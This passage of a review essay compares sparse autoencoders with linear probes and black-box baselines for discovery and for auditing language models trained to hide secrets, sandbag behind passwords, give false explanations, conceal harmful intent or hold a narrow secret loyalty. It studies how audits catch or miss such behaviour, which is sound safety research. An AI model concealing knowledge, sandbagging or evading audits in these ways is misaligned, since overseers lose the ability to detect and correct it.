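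Nanda answered that this experiment was only one reason for the change of mind. SAEs had also failed on several other downstream tasks, their known defects were accumulating, and most of their successes seemed niche or contrived, or involved discovery. Nanda would have accepted a score slightly below the linear probe's, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

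Both seem partly right. A twenty-latent probe might do worse than a linear probe because the dictionary is bad or because limiting the probe to twenty latents hurts it, and the gap alone doesn't show which. But Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, without that limit, and it too lost accuracy under the shift. A perfect SAE would have lost nothing in that test, so the result counts against the SAEs themselves.

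Marks also proposed a rule for deciding whether an SAE's loss to a linear probe counts against interpretability in general or only against SAEs. Under this rule, someone who uses a probe only as a classifier, without making use of the direction it has learned, isn't doing interpretability. If such a probe beats an SAE, the result weakens the case for interpretability in general. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, searched ordinary text for passages that their probe scored highly and found that it relied on punctuation. That is arguably interpretability, so it moves some credit from SAEs to another interpretability method. The rule doesn't affect which detector an engineer should choose, but it means interpretability researchers can't claim an ordinary classifier's success as their own.

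Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the post, agreed with most of this and had become more doubtful about interpretability in general, but still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them. Another participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing a model's "true" concepts. This participant doubted that SAEs suggest better hypotheses than black-box methods that require no training. Marks accepted the comparison but expected only about 35% of interpretability's value to come from unexpected discoveries. Even people sympathetic to SAEs disagreed about how much successful discovery would be worth, and nobody in the exchange had shown that SAEs were the best tool for it.

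### Dividing tasks into known and unknown

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use the objection to explain the evidence in general. They divide tasks by whether the user supplies the concept. In detection, steering and unlearning, the user names it in advance, and SAEs have mostly done badly. In discovery, the user has a question and wants to find the concept that answers it. That concept may already be familiar. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

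One of their two main positive examples is a study by Anthropic researchers of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and the model ended that line with "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on the activations. The other example is hypothesis generation, which means searching a collection of texts for concepts that predict some outcome.

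Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery, because once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the latent. For example, a latent that misses half of the headlines about surprise is a poor detector, but it can still suggest surprise as a hypothesis. The argument holds for false leads, which later checks can expose, but not for concepts missing from the dictionary, which no latent would suggest. In artificial experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs found mainly the most common directions, which suggests that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

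The division is also a post hoc explanation, and one of Peng and Movva's positive examples is a study of hypothesis generation that they led. Their examples would fit equally well with a different division, in which results are negative where strong baselines exist and positive where they don't. Detection has logistic regression as a strong baseline and steering has prompting, while the study of rhyme didn't need to compare its method with another. That study explained a phenomenon, so the intervention was the right test of its claim, but that test can't show that another method would have missed the plan. Telling which division explains the results better requires discovery experiments with serious baselines.

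### Hypotheses from headlines, reviews and speeches

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that generates hypotheses about which features of a text predict an outcome. It trains a small SAE, without labels, on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize whole texts. It doesn't examine the inside of the model that wrote the texts. A regression then predicts the outcome from the SAE's latents, with a sparsity penalty set to keep exactly the desired number of them. For each remaining latent, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. The method repeats this step three times and keeps the most accurate description as a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks".

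They also prove when a good latent leads to a good hypothesis. Let $Z$ be 1 if the latent is active on a text, let $\hat Z$ be 1 if its description is true of the text, and let $Y$ be the outcome, between 0 and 1. The separation score of the latent is the difference it makes to the average outcome:

$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

The description has a score $S(\hat Z)$ with the same definition, and the two scores can differ by at most

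$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision},\ \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Suppose 60% of headlines that activate a latent do well, compared with 45% of the others, so $S(Z)$ is 0.15. If the latent is active on 10% of headlines, its description also fits 10%, and precision and recall are both 0.95, then $\delta = 0.05/0.9 \approx 0.056$, and the description must have a separation score of at least 0.094. If precision and recall are 0.80, $\delta$ is 0.22, which is larger than $S(Z)$, so a positive separation score is no longer guaranteed. The description may still predict well, but someone has to check it on new texts.

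Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three baselines. BERTopic, a topic model, groups texts by clustering their embeddings. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses, then improves the hypotheses using the examples they get wrong. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. In tests with known answers, the methods had to recover the most common topics in Wikipedia articles (the top 5 or 15) or in bills from the US Congress (the top 5). The outcome was positive if a text belonged to any of those topics, and F1 measures how well each hypothesis picked out the texts on its topic. On real data, each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of three outcomes: clicks on headlines, stars in restaurant reviews, and the party of a speaker in Congress.

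| Method | F1, 5 Wikipedia topics | F1, 15 Wikipedia topics | F1, 5 topics in bills | Significant hypotheses on real data, of 60 | Language-model cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 45 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 23 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 24 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 20 | $11.02 |

The whole run on the speeches, including training the SAE, took 18 minutes. At $2 an hour for a GPU, that costs about 60 cents, so the argument about spreading a large training cost over many tasks hardly matters here. The SAE can be this small because it only has to cover one collection of texts.

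HypotheSAEs has an advantage, but it is smaller than one might infer from the count of 45. When all 20 hypotheses from each method are used together to predict the outcome, HypotheSAEs scores an AUROC of 0.69 on headlines and 0.70 on speeches, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 for the best baselines. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC explains slightly more of the variation in ratings (0.78 versus 0.76), but some of its hypotheses nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs finds more specific complaints, such as food poisoning, but some of its hypotheses overlap. About six of its 15 significant hypotheses on reviews concern bad service or rude staff.

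Movva and colleagues generously let the baselines cost up to fifty times as much as HypotheSAEs, but they didn't match everything else. NLParam and HypoGeniC saw at most 20,000 training examples, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. HypoGeniC also proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4o that described the latents. Today's language models are far stronger than either, so the comparison is little evidence of what one could find by reading a large sample of the texts now. The topic model is the more stable baseline, and it came close to HypotheSAEs on the bills for a seventh of the cost.

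Two further comparisons come closer to testing whether the method adds to an existing toolkit. An earlier study of Congress listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. On headlines, adding 15 hypotheses to five from an earlier study that used a language model raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70. Some of these gains may come just from having more hypotheses, so it would help to see the result of adding the same number from BERTopic instead. Peng and colleagues also report that the method does better than a version that selects features from the embeddings without the SAE, which is the most direct evidence that the SAE helps.

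### Finding what nobody asked about

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, extend the idea to questions that have no outcome to predict. Smith and Nanda, who had written the negative post on harmful intent, are co-authors. The method passes any text through a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, records the highest value of each SAE latent, and uses these values as a list of the concepts in the text. Llama only processes the texts, so they can come from people or from other models.

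To look for unexpected associations, they compare how often two latents occur in the same text with how often they would do so by chance. If latents $i$ and $j$ occur in shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the texts, and together in a share $p_{ij}$, their score is

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\ln\big(p_{ij} / (p_i\,p_j)\big)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

A score of 0 means the two in a pair are independent, and 1 means they only occur together. The researchers then discard pairs whose descriptions have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet".

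In one test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with an artificial association, such as Croatian with many emojis, in a collection of 1,000. If all ten texts contain emojis and no other text does, the pair's association score is 1. If 90 other texts also contain emojis, the score falls to 0.5, below the 0.6 cut-off they used on real texts. The SAE method recovered pairs related to the planted associations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to read the texts and list up to ten correlations, found them only some of the time, and its answer changed when the texts were reshuffled.

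This is good evidence that a language model can miss rare patterns that a systematic count would catch. But about 61,500 labelled latents form nearly 1.9 billion pairs, and two latents active only on the same single text also score 1. The experimenters knew which pairs to look for, but an ordinary user wouldn't. A fairer score would count how many pairs a user has to read before reaching a planted one. On real texts, Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by having a language model check the concepts again, and the SAE's pairs still did better on this check than those from a topic model or the language model.

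They also compared the replies of different chatbots. The SAE method found larger differences on average than methods that used only language models. For instance, it found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question more often than nine other models. The methods that used only language models needed two to eight times as many tokens, but this comparison leaves out the compute Goodfire had already used to train the SAE.

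The most convincing example concerns Tulu-3, a model whose training data is public. In 10,000 training examples, mathematical prompts were correlated with a latent for hope in the replies, because of the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding questions. The language-model baseline had missed the pattern. However, counting word sequences in replies to different kinds of prompt is also an easy way to find an exact phrase, and a comparison with that method would show whether the SAE was needed.

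The other two tasks fit less neatly into the division between known and unknown. In clustering, a user can name an aspect of the text and keep only the latents related to it. With "step by step reasoning" as the aspect, the SAE grouped solutions to mathematics problems by how they explained each step, while ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. But the SAE's three example groups were less distinct. A language model given only the group descriptions assigned 68% of texts to the correct group on average, compared with 78% for ordinary embeddings. A stronger baseline would use a language model to describe the reasoning style of each solution, then cluster the descriptions.

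In retrieval, SAEs matched or beat the baselines in most cases, even though the user states the full concept in advance. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that was stuck in one, repeating "de la peur et". Combining the SAE with the strongest baseline worked better than using either alone.

| Task | Does the user name the concept? | Result for SAEs |
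|---|---|---|
| Detecting labelled concepts | Yes | Worse than linear probes |
| Steering towards a topic | Yes | Worse than prompting |
| Keeping regular expressions out of code | Yes | Better than the alternatives tested |
| Finding texts with a stated property | Yes | As good as embeddings, or better |
| Finding concepts that predict an outcome | No | Better than a topic model and two language-model methods |
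| Finding planted associations | No | More reliable than a language model |
| Finding shortcuts and wrong labels in a dataset | No | Useful, but linear probes found some too |

The division describes a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. Peng and colleagues accept some of them, and in the 2026 version of their paper they soften their 2025 claim, allowing that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts too. Among discovery tasks, Marks points to an auditing game in which searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. But Nanda had said in March 2025, before the results on planted associations, that the best applications of SAEs were mostly in discovery, so those results were a real test of the idea, and they supported it. Some newer work combines both kinds of task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an SAE to find unfamiliar signs of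 AI-written text, then builds detectors on those signs.

### How to score a discovery

A discovery has no label to compare with, but researchers can still score it by testing its predictions on new data, planting patterns for the method to find, or asking people to judge it.

To test proposed concepts on new data, researchers set some texts aside before the search, label them for each concept, and check whether the concept still predicts the outcome. The number of significant hypotheses depends heavily on how many texts they set aside. Suppose a concept appears in half of 12,000 speeches. Movva and colleagues used a threshold of $p < 0.0025$ to correct for testing 20 hypotheses. At that threshold, the concept is significant if the share of Republican speakers differs by about 3 percentage points between speeches with and without it. With 1,200 speeches, the difference would need to be about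 9 points. The threshold also has to be stricter when more concepts are tested. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends generating and testing many concepts together, and with 1,000 concepts the same correction would require $p < 0.00005$.

A hypothesis can pass this test and still mislead. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign of a Republican speaker that HypotheSAEs found. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers and managed much of their business, so the phrase may reflect a party's majority more than its views. Speeches from the following Congress, which Democrats controlled, would help settle whether it does. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) offers another remedy, which is to account for background variables, such as a speaker's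 role, when selecting latents.

Planting a pattern largely answers the complaint about known concepts, because the experimenter knows the concept but the method doesn't. It is still hard to decide whether the method's answer matches the planted pattern. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) describes studies that compare the wording of a hypothesis with a reference answer, which penalizes correct answers that are worded differently. Asking a language model to compare meanings can be too lenient. In the test on Wikipedia articles, "hurricanes or tropical storms" received full marks for a topic limited to the Atlantic, although its F1 was 0.52. Reporting both the language model's score and F1 is safer.

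Planted patterns should also be harder to detect than common topics. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) plants 351 mechanisms in artificial data tables with realistic variable names and ranges. Some effects apply only to one subgroup, and others reverse when the data are split into groups. A method that looks for one overall association would miss many of these.

Human judges can assess whether a hypothesis is new or useful, which the other tests can't. Peng and colleagues report that raters found the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs more helpful than those from the baselines. Such a study should mix the hypotheses from all methods and hide where each came from, since raters may favour a method they have heard of. It also needs enough judgements. With 60 independent comparisons between two equally good methods, the share that favours one of them has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points,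 so a result of 57% could easily be due to chance.

### Removing a known bias without labels that isolate it

Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in cases where people know which concept they want to remove but have no data that separates it from the one they want to keep. The division between known and unknown concepts leaves these cases out. Suppose every nurse in a set of labelled biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier that has learned gender makes the same predictions on this data as one that has learned profession, so the labels can't show which concept a linear probe has learned.

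SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues proposed for this problem, replaces the missing labels with a person's judgement. It first trains a classifier on the biased data and finds the latents that most affect its predictions. A person then reads what activates each latent and selects those that seem to concern gender. Finally, SHIFT sets the selected latents to zero, so the classifier has to rely on the rest. Testing the classifier on biographies of male nurses and female professors, which were not used in training, shows whether this worked. Marks knows of only one other technique that can work under these conditions, a concept bottleneck network, which predicts from a list of concepts that people named in advance.

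Deleting gendered words before training does about as well as SHIFT. It is a fair baseline because, like SHIFT, it relies on a person's knowledge of gender and needs no extra labels. Marks is less confident in SHIFT as a result, but thinks the argument for trying it on harder tasks still holds. That seems reasonable, though SHIFT still has to be shown to work on such a task. Asking a language model to name each person's profession would be another natural baseline, since it needs no biased labels.

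A harder case is a model that might tell people either what it believes or what it expects them to believe. The two usually match when people know the right answer, and the difference is hard to label when people don't know it. Deleting words wouldn't help in this case. One commenter doubted that such problems would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. A fair test would therefore give one team an SAE and another team the same amount of time to write examples that separate the two concepts.

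Marks also considers it fair to test SAE probes by letting a person exclude latents that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person, and recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the shift. A person might choose better than the model, but for a fair comparison the linear probe would need the same help. For example, someone could read the passages it scores highest and remove any shortcuts they reveal from the training data.

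## Hidden-knowledge tasks and strong black-box baselines

Researchers can plant a secret in a model by training it to use a fact that it will not state. They then test which methods recover the fact without labelled examples of it. The model has to represent the fact internally to use it, which seems to give white-box methods an advantage. But the fact also has to affect the model's text, so an auditor may be able to find it there without looking inside the model.

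### Why asking once is a weak baseline

Suppose a model gives away its secret in 5% of its replies. An auditor who asks once will probably conclude that questioning doesn't work. If each reply has a chance $p$ of revealing the secret, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ replies does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

which is 87% for $p = 0.05$ and $n = 40$. The auditor also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Taking the most common answer works if the wrong ones are scattered. If the model usually gives the same false answer, more samples only make the auditor more confident in it.

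Varying the wording helps because a model's replies to a single question tend to evade it in the same way. The auditor can also ask indirect questions, whose answers depend on the secret without naming it, or have the model continue someone else's text. Training a model to keep a secret mostly shapes its replies as an assistant, and the secrecy may not carry over to other kinds of text.

Few-shot fine-tuning needs more than black-box access, but it doesn't require understanding the model's internals, so a white-box method should have to beat it too. The main early evidence comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single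 good solution often recovered most of the hidden ability without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others. Locked models fine-tuned on a weaker model's demonstrations did better than that model but never reached their full ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues hid an ability, which an auditor can demonstrate in training examples. When the model hides a fact instead, an auditor who doesn't know the fact can't write examples that state it, so the closest equivalent is to fine-tune the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

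The baseline and the white-box method also need the same number of queries, including those used to choose the wording of the prompts. If a tool reads activations from ten conversations, the baseline should get at least the text of those ten. Whoever makes the guess must not know the secret. When guesses are open-ended, whoever grades them should know the secret but not which method produced each guess.

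### Three models with secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduces three kinds of secret-keeping model. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The User Gender model answers questions about the user's health or clothes as if it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it. The third model follows an extra instruction, such as replying in Polish, that is encoded in Base64 in its prompt, and refuses to reveal it. The first two are versions of Gemma 2 9B and the third is a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

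A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and the output of one tool. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated each instruction guess for similarity to the true instruction, and the best one counted. Cywiński and colleagues tuned both the black-box and the white-box tools on separate validation data. The table gives the auditor's scores, out of 100, when the exchange was a direct request for the secret.

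| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Taboo | Secret instruction | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of active SAE latents | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| A reply after adding noise to the activations | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| The model's continuation of a begun answer | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| The model's continuation of the user's side | 7 | 97 | 98 |

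The white-box tools, including the logit lens (used here to read word predictions from a middle layer), clearly beat the first row on two of the three secrets. A paper with only that row as its baseline could have reported a success for interpretability. But the continuation methods, which are black-box, do much better than the white-box tools on the same two secrets.

Every method failed on Taboo, but black-box methods can do better. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed one English token, and success rose notably when Cywiński and colleagues combined continuation with asking for the word in another language. The white-box tools may instead have failed because the activations didn't contain the word, since a model doesn't need to represent it to refuse a direct request.

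The white-box tools did better on Taboo when the auditor saw an ordinary hint instead of a refusal. The auditor named the word 42% of the time from the hint alone and 84% of the time with the logit lens added. Applying the same tool to the original Gemma model lowered the score to 19%, so the useful signal came from the planted secret. But the baseline is a single hint. If the auditor could guess separately from ten hints, each with an independent 42% chance of success, the right word would come up at least twice about 96% of the time. Repetition would identify the word only if the wrong guesses were scattered, and hints from one model may not be independent. Still, ten hints are easy to collect, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation could uncover such secrets without special tools.

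An earlier paper by Cywiński and three of the same colleagues, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), found that the logit lens and SAEs outperformed simple black-box strategies on Taboo. White-box tools again did very well on Taboo in a first draft of the later study. The researchers traced this to their training data, which was entirely about the secret and had biased the model's activations towards it. When they retrained the Taboo and User Gender models with ten times as much unrelated chat data, most of the advantage disappeared.

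### Activation oracles on the same tasks

Two months later, the same tasks served as a test for a new white-box method. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. The oracle receives a prompt with placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as what the secret word is. After its second layer, each placeholder's activation $h$ becomes

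$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is an activation from the model under study. The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation it joins, so the oracle can read vectors from different layers.

On the secret instruction task, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for embedding similarity, the best earlier white-box method, and 97% for continuation, the best black-box method (see the table above). On Taboo, the oracle scored 21%, against 4% for the best white-box baseline and 7% for the best black-box one. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks, Taboo and User Gender.

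Karvonen and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the earlier study, so the comparison varies more than the tool. The earlier Taboo scores average over three secret words, while Karvonen and colleagues describe twenty Taboo models. The earlier tools passed their output to a small auditor, while the oracle is as large as the model it studies and answers questions directly. This difference in size matters most for the secret instruction task. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that can't decode Base64, because one that can decode it could read the instruction straight from the prompt. The oracle for this task is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, which has some ability to decode Base64. It may therefore reconstruct the encoded text from the activations and decode it without finding any hidden knowledge. Giving the encoded text to the original 70B model would show how much of the 59% this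 explains.

The oracle also needs a lot of training data, though not much compute. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Training took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 9B and 90 GPU-hours on H200s for the 70B model, which comes to $24 and $180 at $2 per GPU-hour. The same oracle works on any fine-tuned version of its base model, so the cost per task is a minor objection, although continuation needs no training.

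The training data are a larger concern because they include 336,000 labelled classification examples, 48,000 of them about gender, which is the secret in the User Gender test. The other tools had no such training. However, an oracle trained only on questions about system prompts reached 91% on that test with its best learning rate, so the gender labels aren't essential. With the second-best learning rate it reached only 65%, while the oracle trained on the full mixture was much less sensitive to this setting. The extra data may have made training more reliable rather than taught the oracle the answer.

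In later work, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call the reconstruction problem "text inversion" and treat it as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles. But they also show that a test can underrate an oracle by giving it too few activations. When asked why a Qwen model was about to backtrack partway through its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last fifty. The higher score beat the black-box baseline, in which Qwen was given the full text and asked the same question.

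Repeated sampling helps here as well. On a Taboo task, single answers from an oracle were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, precision rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% remained. A black-box baseline can use the same rule, so it should get the same number of samples. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies how fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, which agreement between answers can't fix.

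### Models that give no reasons, or false ones

*Pando* varies whether its models explain their decisions truthfully, to separate what a white-box tool adds from what better questioning would have found. Its 720 models are versions of Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model's decisions follow a hidden rule that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give no reason, and the rest learned to cite a false rule based on other fields.

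Every method gets the same ten decisions by the model, made on randomly chosen inputs. GPT-5.1 reads these decisions together with one tool's output and proposes a rule, which GPT-4.1 applies to 90 further inputs. Only the tool's output changes between methods, so no method can score higher because of a better pipeline. The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions that each method predicted correctly.

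| What the method adds to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's continuation of a begun explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
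| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, with a vote among decision trees in place of GPT | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Reading the explanation beats every white-box tool when the explanation is true, but does worse than ignoring it when it is false. In the other two conditions, only plain gradients and RelP, a refinement of them, remain useful. Both estimate how much each field contributed to a particular decision. A further analysis suggests that the other methods fail because they mostly show what the model is reading about, which the auditor can already see. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variance in RelP's scores, but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mainly on which field was being scored.

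The last row shows the results of a program with no white-box access. It collects decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. In the false-explanation condition it comes within 0.2 points of RelP, so most of RelP's gain there disappears against a better black-box method. The program has an unfair advantage, since it was written with the knowledge that the hidden rule is a decision tree. RelP is still better at identifying which fields matter, with an F1 of 75.6% against the program's 70.7% in the same condition.

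This bears on a theorem in *Pando* about how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $A$ is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information listed, then

$$0 \le A(D,V,W) - A(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures what the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. For an ideal predictor, the tool can add at most 7 percentage points if $I$ is 0.01 nats, and nothing if $I$ is zero. A real auditor can still gain from a tool that only repeats what the ten decisions already imply, if the tool makes that information easier to see. The voting program shows that GPT-5.1 had left some of that information unused, so RelP's gain over GPT-5.1 alone doesn't have to come from new information from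 inside the model.

A stronger baseline would also choose its own queries. An auditor who changes one field at a time and checks whether the decision flips gets much the same information as a gradient provides, but the ten inputs in *Pando* are random. Computing a gradient takes roughly as much compute as two further passes through the model, so a baseline with equal compute would get about thirty queries. In the two harder conditions, RelP leads by about 10 points with three queries, and its lead narrows as the number of queries grows. The white-box side, by contrast, was tuned extensively. An AI agent spent 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve it and gained only one or two points over RelP.

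### A black-box method that reads faint signals

The usual black-box test for whether a set of replies hides something is to show them to a language model and ask. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) shows that this baseline can be weak even when the replies contain a strong signal. A chat version of the Olmo 3 7B model answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. In one condition, a hidden system prompt gave it a secret wish to harm the user but told it to act helpfully. Amram removed every answer that a filter flagged as at all suspicious, and the rest looked like ordinary advice.

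Amram then scored the replies with Olmo's base model. Given a reply $x$ and two descriptions of an assistant, $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$\Lambda(x) = \ln P(x \mid a) - \ln P(x \mid b)$$

A reply's score is positive if the reply is more probable after the first description than after the second. The auditor adds up the scores of several replies. With thirty replies, the total separated the secretly harmful model from a model without a system prompt with an AUROC of 0.94. When prompted to choose between the two, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.48, and the model that had written the replies had 0.36.

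Most of the power comes from adding up weak evidence. In a simpler test, Amram compared number sequences from a model told to love owls with those from a model told to love trains. One sequence gave an AUROC of 0.62 and thirty gave 0.96. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC for $k$ sequences is

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.62)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $k = 30$ this gives 0.95, almost exactly what Amram measured. An auditor who judged the method on one reply would have thought it barely useful.

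The method needs only text from the model under study, so it should be one of the black-box baselines for white-box tools. It doesn't need the matching base model either, since Qwen's base model scored 0.82 on Olmo's answers. But the auditor has to supply the hypotheses. With six candidate prompts, the base model chose the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. A general description of an assistant with a hidden intention didn't work as a replacement for specific hypotheses, because it also flagged the owl-loving model, which had no hidden intention.

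The prompted classifiers were weak partly because of how people use them. An earlier version of the paper used owl-loving and eagle-loving number sequences as its main example. The classifiers did about as well as the base model on that example after Amram corrected for their preference for one answer position. In another comparison, of owl-loving sequences with ordinary ones, the prompted Olmo model had an AUROC of 0.02, meaning it separated them almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. An auditor with a few labelled examples could reverse the labels and get 0.98, well above the base model's 0.70. Reversing the labels on secret harm would raise the AUROC only from 0.36 to 0.64, so the main result still holds.

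A secret in a system prompt may also be easier to detect than one that a model has learned in training. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions. Several black-box methods mostly failed to detect this, even when the auditors had partial information. White-box methods have more room to improve on black-box baselines for that kind of secret.

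### How the test model changes the result

The retrained Taboo models had already shown that a white-box tool can win because of how the test model was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this with 61 small models built on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each had one of three habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. If a tool then recovers the habit from one model but not another, the difference comes from how the habit was trained in.

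The differences were large. One of the training methods mixed examples of the habit into OLMo's original preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice. Activation oracles and steering each usually got one of their two lowest scores on models trained this way. The ranking of the other training methods depended on the habit, the base model and the tool. Even new training data for the same submarine habit changed the scores.

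The habits were even harder to find after distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the replies of a model that already has the habit. Oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the students avoid the unnatural style of the original training data, which may have been what the tools were detecting. They recommend that benchmarks include several training methods and compare models that show the habit equally strongly.

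The check on black-box methods was less demanding. A language model tried to identify each habit from replies to unrelated questions and rarely succeeded, but the habits appear in such replies only about 0.14% of the time. An auditor who asked about many subjects, including food, would have had a much better chance. The low black-box scores therefore don't show that these habits require white-box tools.

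Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that training can also damage a test model, which may make a method look worse than it is. They tested 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando* and found that their general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. A judge could also easily tell their reasoning from the original's. Some had learned to answer so briefly that they gave no explanation when asked, which weakens the black-box baseline. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with preference pairs, most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain its poor result in *Pando*, although the evidence is only a correlation.

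The two studies also cast doubt on chat data as a remedy. Szablewski and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated data into the training data. Across eight comparisons with oracles, this made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in such data made their models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up its style. However, their models had no activation-level traces to remove, while the first Taboo models apparently did. It seems best to test for such traces and add chat data only if they are there.

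Wang and colleagues instead recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original model's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

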